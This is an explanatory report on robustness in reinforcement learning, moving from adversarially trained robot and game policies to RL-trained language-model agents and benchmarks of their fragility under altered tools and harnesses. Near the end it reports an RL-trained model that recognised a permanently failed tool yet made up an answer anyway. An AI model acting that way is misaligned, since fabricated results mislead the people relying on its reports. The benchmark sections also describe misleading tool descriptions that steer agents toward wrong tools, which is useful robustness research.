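B is a constant, so maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and B = 1. A policy that always takes the better action has a worst-case reward of 0, because the opponent uses its whole budget to reduce that action's reward. Choosing each action half the time raises the worst-case reward to 0.59.

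The theorem also covers changed dynamics, but only with a modified reward that includes the logarithm of the original one. The strength of the entropy bonus and the policy determine which changes are covered, so an engineer can't directly specify a range such as poles of up to 1.2 metres. Entropy bonuses take little extra compute and are worth trying, but the agent still needs to be tested on the longer pole.

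| Method | What it protects against | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing opponent | forces at chosen points | a maximum force |
| Worst share | variants in the training distribution | the range and the share |
| Smoothing | noise in the observations | a maximum change per reading |
| Entropy bonus | some changes in reward and dynamics | the strength of the bonus and the policy's entropy |

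### Protection against the wrong change

A policy trained against one kind of change may be no better prepared for another. Korkmaz compared ordinary Atari policies with ones trained by SA-DDQN and RADIAL, under changes such as blur, rotation and brightness. Over a wide range of brightness settings, an adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed while an ordinary one did almost as well as before. This is probably because the adversarial noise used in training mostly alters fine detail, while brightness changes the whole image.

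Korkmaz's results support the claim that protection against small pixel noise can make a policy more fragile under some natural changes, but not the broader conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust policies. In a comparison on *Bank Heist* and *Pong*, most of the changes ruined all three kinds of policy. Korkmaz reused settings that had already caused severe losses in earlier tests of ordinary policies, so the adversarially trained ones had little room to do worse. On blurred images of *Bank Heist*, the SA-DDQN policy lost 0.3 per cent of its performance while the ordinary policy lost 98 per cent.

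Wang and Liu found a similar mismatch in Overcooked. These are averages over their six kitchens for agents trained by self-play:

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random items | Chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra steps | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Wang and Liu's method | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL had trained the agents to withstand changes of at most 1/255 in any input. An onion on a counter changes some inputs by far more than that, so the training gave little protection against the changes in the test. Simply varying the starting kitchen worked much better.

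Wang and Liu's method first trains the agent to act in disturbed kitchens roughly as it does in normal ones, then continues with reinforcement learning. Without the first stage, a badly disturbed agent may earn no reward and so have nothing to learn from. Their agents also improved in normal kitchens, so robustness doesn't always reduce normal performance. However, the same attack method generated both the training cases and the test cases, and a different search might find worse placements.

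Engineers can also try to protect a trained policy by filtering its observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, on a simulated moon lander and a highway-driving task. Some filters did more harm than the attacks. One highway agent kept its full score under attack, but averaging its last three observations cut the score to about 54 per cent, perhaps because averaging makes the agent react late. The same filter helped one lander, raising its score under attack from 59 to 75 per cent of normal. A filter meant to detect attacks reduced another lander's return below zero.

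*RoAd-RL* doesn't test adversarial training, so these failures aren't evidence against it. The benchmark may overstate how well the filters work, because it calculates each attack without accounting for them. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker account for the filter, compressing or smoothing the images recovered much less of the lost performance. Before installing a filter, an engineer should test it both without an attack and against an attacker who knows about it.

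### Too much caution and unstable training

The uncertainty set can be too large as well as too small. If it includes a variant on which every policy scores 0, the lowest return is 0 for every policy, so maximising it doesn't favour any of them. One remedy is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the policy's return on a variant and the best possible return there. In the example with two actions, action 1 has a regret of 0 normally and 5 when disturbed, while action 2 has a regret of 2 normally and 0 when disturbed, so action 2 is still the better choice. A variant on which every policy scores 0 adds no regret, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. But calculating regret requires the best possible return on each variant, which is often unknown.

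Even with a sensible set, training two policies against each other can fail in ways that ordinary training doesn't. Suppose the robot leans by x, the opponent pushes with force y, and the robot's reward is xy. The robot raises x when y is positive, and the opponent lowers y when x is positive:

x_new = x + ηy

y_new = y − ηx

Here η is the learning rate. The stable solution is x = y = 0, but each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, (x, y) is about 64 per cent further from the solution after 100 updates. The robot keeps adapting to an opponent that has already changed direction. Real training is more complicated, but it can circle in the same way, as the policy learns to resist the latest attack and forgets earlier ones.

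Training also fails if the opponent is too strong, because the robot falls immediately and learns nothing. Engineers can start with weak disturbances and strengthen them gradually, update the two sides at different speeds, and keep old opponents in the training mixture. In the nine rounds of Go training, the defender's training data included games from all the earlier rounds, and the defender continued to beat the old adversaries. The process still required a lot of compute, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences.

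### The case for training against an opponent

Supporters can reply that a defence can still be useful even if a new attack breaks it. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a Go program against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect it fully. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining victims against its adversaries made them much more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms, which is some evidence that protection can carry over between attacks.

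Another reply is that the test is harsh, because the victim's policy stays fixed while the adversary gets millions of attempts. Gleave told Filan that he would probably lose at chess to someone who could keep playing him and erasing his memory, because they would eventually find a move he always responded to badly. A policy that could learn from its first few defeats would be harder to exploit, but current methods usually need far more games than that to learn.

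How much this matters depends on whether anyone is trying to make the policy fail. A warehouse robot faces wear, weather and changing loads, which aren't chosen to make it fail. Its engineer can reasonably train on the measured range of conditions, search that range for bad combinations, and add any that could realistically occur to the training mixture. A trading agent faces competitors who can study its behaviour and keep trying to exploit it. Its owner should expect a fixed policy to have exploitable weaknesses even after adversarial training, and should limit how much the agent can lose before a person steps in.

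## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learnt from one family of tasks. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining that produces the base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the base model better at solving problems or using software tools. This reinforcement learning may fail with some training settings, and the trained model may fail when its tools or instructions change.

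### What counts as the environment

The policy is the language model. It observes all the text so far, and its action is the next token or, if actions are defined more broadly, a complete tool call such as a database search. The environment includes the wording of the task, the names and formats of the tools, and the error messages. It also includes the harness, the software that passes text between the model and its tools and shortens the history when it gets too long. During training there is also a grader, usually a program that checks the answer and assigns the reward.

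Unlike a pole's length, these settings have no natural scale. Counting how many parts of the harness differ is an unreliable measure of change, because replacing one tool's description may do more harm than changing three other parts.

Many recipes use an algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the model writes several answers, and each answer's advantage is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

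If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### When the answers become too similar

Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers so alike that it stops discovering better ones. If a model uses a promising method in 1 per cent of its answers, a group of 16 answers has a 15 per cent chance of including that method. If the model uses it in 0.1 per cent of its answers, the chance falls to 1.6 per cent.

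*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls this entropy collapse and attributes it mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Training makes these tokens more likely, which takes probability away from all the alternatives. The paper proposes adjusting how much these tokens count in training. Choosing tokens more randomly when generating answers is simpler, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this only delays the collapse.

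### Two programs with the same weights

Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Even with identical weights, the two can give the same token different probabilities, because they round numbers and order their calculations differently. The update then uses data from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether it matters that the program generating a model's text and the program training the model give the same tokens different probabilities. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's. The researchers then built a generating program that matched the training program exactly and compared it with a standard one. With the standard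 program, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched program and the same training recipe, the reward reached 0.753 and the maths score 0.534.

This is strong evidence that rounding differences can ruin a run, because nothing else in the training setup changed. A software update could therefore make training fail even though the task, model and hyperparameters are the same.

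*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training, along with noise in the gradients, so it is not just a fixed numerical error. It proposes lowering the learning rate when the average answer suddenly gets longer, which it found to be an early warning of instability. The two explanations are compatible, because a lower learning rate may stop small differences from building up. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other remedies, including a more precise number format and weighting each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, with a cap on extreme weights.

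### The same recipe on different base models

Whether training works can depend on the base model, which is part of the training procedure rather than the environment. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 49.4 per cent on a test of 500 maths problems before this training. Correct rewards added 29.1 points, rewards for particular wrong answers added 24.1, and random rewards added 21.4. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from the wrong-answer and random rewards or got worse.

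Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's limit on the size of each update favours behaviour that is already common in the base model. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without code. Training on useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65 to over 90 per cent. The increase in code use explains only part of the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

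*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. It also notes that the prompt format probably lowered the starting score, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the format.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of familiar test questions by generating new arithmetic problems. They applied the same recipe to versions of one OLMo model saved at different stages of its initial training:

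| Base model saved | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Early in the next stage, with more specialised data | 13.5% | not given here | 26.8 points |

A version from very early in pretraining gained less than 1 point with either kind of reward. The starting score predicted these differences poorly. Two versions that started at 3.5 per cent reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards.

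Random rewards were also unreliable. Among 12 versions from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and that gain came mostly from four of eight runs. Mao and colleagues show that random rewards can improve a model on new problems, so memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains.

An engineer who reads about a new training recipe should therefore check which base models it was tested on. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods that need few or no correct answers, and both improved Qwen models but often did not improve others. A control run with random rewards also helps. If the control improves as much as the real run, the rise in score isn't evidence that the model learnt from the reward.

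### Recipes that stay stable at scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time looking for a stable recipe. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. To each run they fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

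where R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used, A is the score at which the curve levels off, M is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1 and M = 2,000 GPU-hours, for example, a run makes 80 per cent of its eventual gain by 8,000 hours.

The curve separates changes that raise the final score, A, from changes that only help training reach it sooner. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer, which reduces the mismatch between the two programs, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The order of the training problems and the method of normalising advantages mostly affected speed.

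Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted a performance curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Performance was also predictable with a larger model and when training on maths and code together. But some of the alternatives they tested became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a short trial can miss a later collapse.

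The ScaleRL results are good evidence that training can be stable for a long time, but not that it succeeds reliably on every variant. Each run used to test a component of ScaleRL took 16,000 GPU-hours. Supporting a 95 per cent success rate would require 59 successful runs, or 944,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the total for the whole study.

### AgentRobustBench

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen models that call software tools. It altered 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure in real software or on published research. With the original tasks, this made 3,721 test cases. The 21 models included agents trained by reinforcement learning, their base models and OpenAI's o4-mini.

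| Class | What changes | Kinds of change | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | typing errors or rewording in the request or tool descriptions | 4 | under 5 points |
| Action | an extra tool with the same name or a similar function | 6 | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | misleading names or claims about a tool's cost or speed | 6 | about 40 points |
| Transition | an error message after the first tool call | 6 | about 30 points |

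The "reward" class changes the information a model uses to choose between tools, not the reward used in training. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, even when its description gave a higher cost. The loss of 40 points is somewhat uncertain because one of the five benchmarks had no suitable tasks for this class, so the altered tasks cover only about two-thirds of the 199 tasks in the unaltered average.

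Larger models were more accurate on normal tasks but not consistently more robust. In LoopTool, a family of agents trained by reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 30 points after a tool error, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 40.

The benchmark also makes it possible to compare versions of the same model before and after training. These accuracies for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters come from subtracting the reported losses from the accuracy on normal tasks:

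| Training | Normal tasks | Misleading tool information | After a tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 0.608 | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Supervised, normal tasks | 0.598 | 0.155 | 0.021 |
| Reinforcement learning, normal tasks | 0.638 | 0.188 | 0.323 |
| Reinforcement learning, altered tasks | 0.643 | 0.312 | 0.412 |

Reinforcement learning on normal tasks slightly improved the model's accuracy on them but made it worse at recovering from errors. The same happened with a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model, although the drop for Llama was only about 1 point. The model trained to imitate correct examples (second row) hardly ever recovered, so reinforcement learning harmed recovery much less than imitation did.

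### What randomised training recovered

The last row of the table shows a form of domain randomisation. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues kept the training method from the third row but replaced its roughly 4,000 normal tasks with altered ones, drawn evenly from the 16 kinds of change in the first three classes. They left out tool errors, which occur only while a tool is running.

The loss from misleading tool information fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and the loss after a tool error fell from 31.5 to 23.1, both reductions of a little over a quarter. Accuracy on normal tasks stayed about the same, and the losses from extra tools and altered wording hardly changed. An equal mixture of normal and altered tasks did almost as well overall.

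The recovery from tool errors is more surprising because such errors never occurred in training. Failures fell from 808 to 702 out of 1,194 cases. Cases where the model gave up without a second tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while incorrect second calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the training seems to have made the model more persistent. About half of the improvement only made up for what the model had lost in reinforcement learning on normal tasks.

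The scoring favours persistence, since a model earns full credit by repeating the right call after any kind of error. In real use, repeating a call often works after a time-out but rarely after a rejected password. The confidence intervals also account only for the choice of test tasks, so they do not include any variation that could come from training the same model again with another seed.

The researchers also trained only on changes from the observation and action classes. This raised accuracy with misleading tool information, a class left out of training, from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent. The gain was much smaller than when training included that class, which raised accuracy to 30.3 per cent.

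### Current models under altered instructions and tools

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 25 professional tasks, such as investment banking and legal work, and 25 tasks using everyday software. It removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. Every altered task could still be solved, although the model sometimes had to ask for missing information.

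| Model | Professional, normal | Professional, altered | Software, normal | Software, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of ten models | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the normal professional tasks but lost 41 points when the tasks changed. With only 25 tasks in each set, the exact ranking is uncertain, but a loss that large is hard to attribute to chance. These models went through several kinds of training, so the results don't show how much of their fragility comes from reinforcement learning.

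In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool description did about four times as much harm as adding or removing a tool. A false description causes no error message, so the model gets no sign that anything is wrong. *OccuBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in nine leading models, which completed 62.6 per cent of tasks when tools returned explicit errors but only 53.4 per cent when tools returned incomplete data without warning.

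Open errors may be a smaller problem for the best models than *AgentRobustBench* suggests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that most models it tested recovered reliably from tool errors, with robustness scores near 1.0 on one benchmark. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that this score is accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The same calculation on *AgentRobustBench* gives o4-mini about 0.61 after a tool error. The number of attempts allowed may partly explain the difference, since *AgentRobustBench* gives agents only one more turn after the error, while agents in longer tasks can try several times.

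### Changing the harness

In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent to an experiment with different pole lengths. They divided the harness into five parts: the general instructions, the tools, the format of results, how the history is handled, and the working procedure. Three versions of each part gave 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together equally often, and tested on 18 others and on Claude Code, a commercial harness outside the 243.

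The success rates for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

| Training | Original harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | not reported | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

After training on one harness, scores were nearly 12 points lower on the new combinations than on the original harness. Training on 18 harnesses reduced this gap to 1 point and barely lowered the score on the original harness. The improvement on Claude Code was smaller, probably because the 18 test harnesses only recombined familiar parts, while Claude Code was new as a whole.

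More variety wasn't always better. With a smaller model and the same training budget, training on the 18 balanced harnesses worked better than training on either 18 random ones or all 243. With all 243, the model had less practice on each one.

Training on recorded examples can make a model depend even more on the harness used in training. *Orchard* (2026) reports that coding models solved 53.5 to 57.9 per cent of problems with that harness but only 19.0 to 28.0 per cent with another.

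The effect of the harness varies widely among leading models. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 66.5 and 73.1 on general tasks across seven harnesses. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3 per cent of tasks with Claude Code but 69.8 per cent with Codex, OpenAI's harness. GLM-5.1 scored about 78 or 79 per cent with each of four harnesses, including Codex, so a better policy for Codex existed, and at least 8 points of Claude's loss were not due to Codex being a harder environment. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found differences of at most 0.035 across three harnesses when it compared the best of three attempts by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a Kimi model.

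### Does pretraining supply the missing variety?

Pretraining might give a language model the variety that domain randomisation adds for robots, because the training text expresses the same idea in many ways. An agent trained from scratch to balance one pole has no experience of other poles.

The results on wording support this idea. All 21 models in *AgentRobustBench* lost less than 5 points from typing errors and rewording, whereas moving a game's shields by a few pixels can disrupt an Atari agent's play. Skills learnt in one harness also carry over to others. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, training on one harness raised success on the new combinations from 34.8 to 48.1 per cent. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports smaller gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points on two harnesses its model had not trained on.

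However, pretraining does not appear to supply all the necessary variety, because adding more during reinforcement learning still helped. In *OpenForgeRL*, training on all three harnesses raised the gains on those two to 9.5 and 20.3 points. In *AgentRobustBench*, training on altered tasks also helped, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

Reinforcement learning can also weaken abilities that the base model already had. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to use tools in a simulated environment. As training went on, the model performed better in that environment but got worse at coping with misleading tool names and empty results. It still did better than a model trained on examples. Both did badly when the tools had to be used in the reverse order, even though the instructions described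 the new order.

Another failure resembles that of the *CoinRun* agent, which ran past the coin. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the model trained by reinforcement learning often recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem could be solved, so the model gets no reward for stopping. To correct this, training would have to include some impossible tasks and reward the model for reporting that it cannot complete them. More varied wording would not help.

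Pretraining therefore seems to help most with changes in how a task is expressed, and less with changes in what the tools do or what the agent should do when they fail. A coding agent, for example, would probably benefit more from training with several harnesses, misleading tool descriptions and failed commands than with thousands of rephrased requests. Engineers can then test whether the agent handles changes it has not practised by keeping one harness and one kind of failure out of training.
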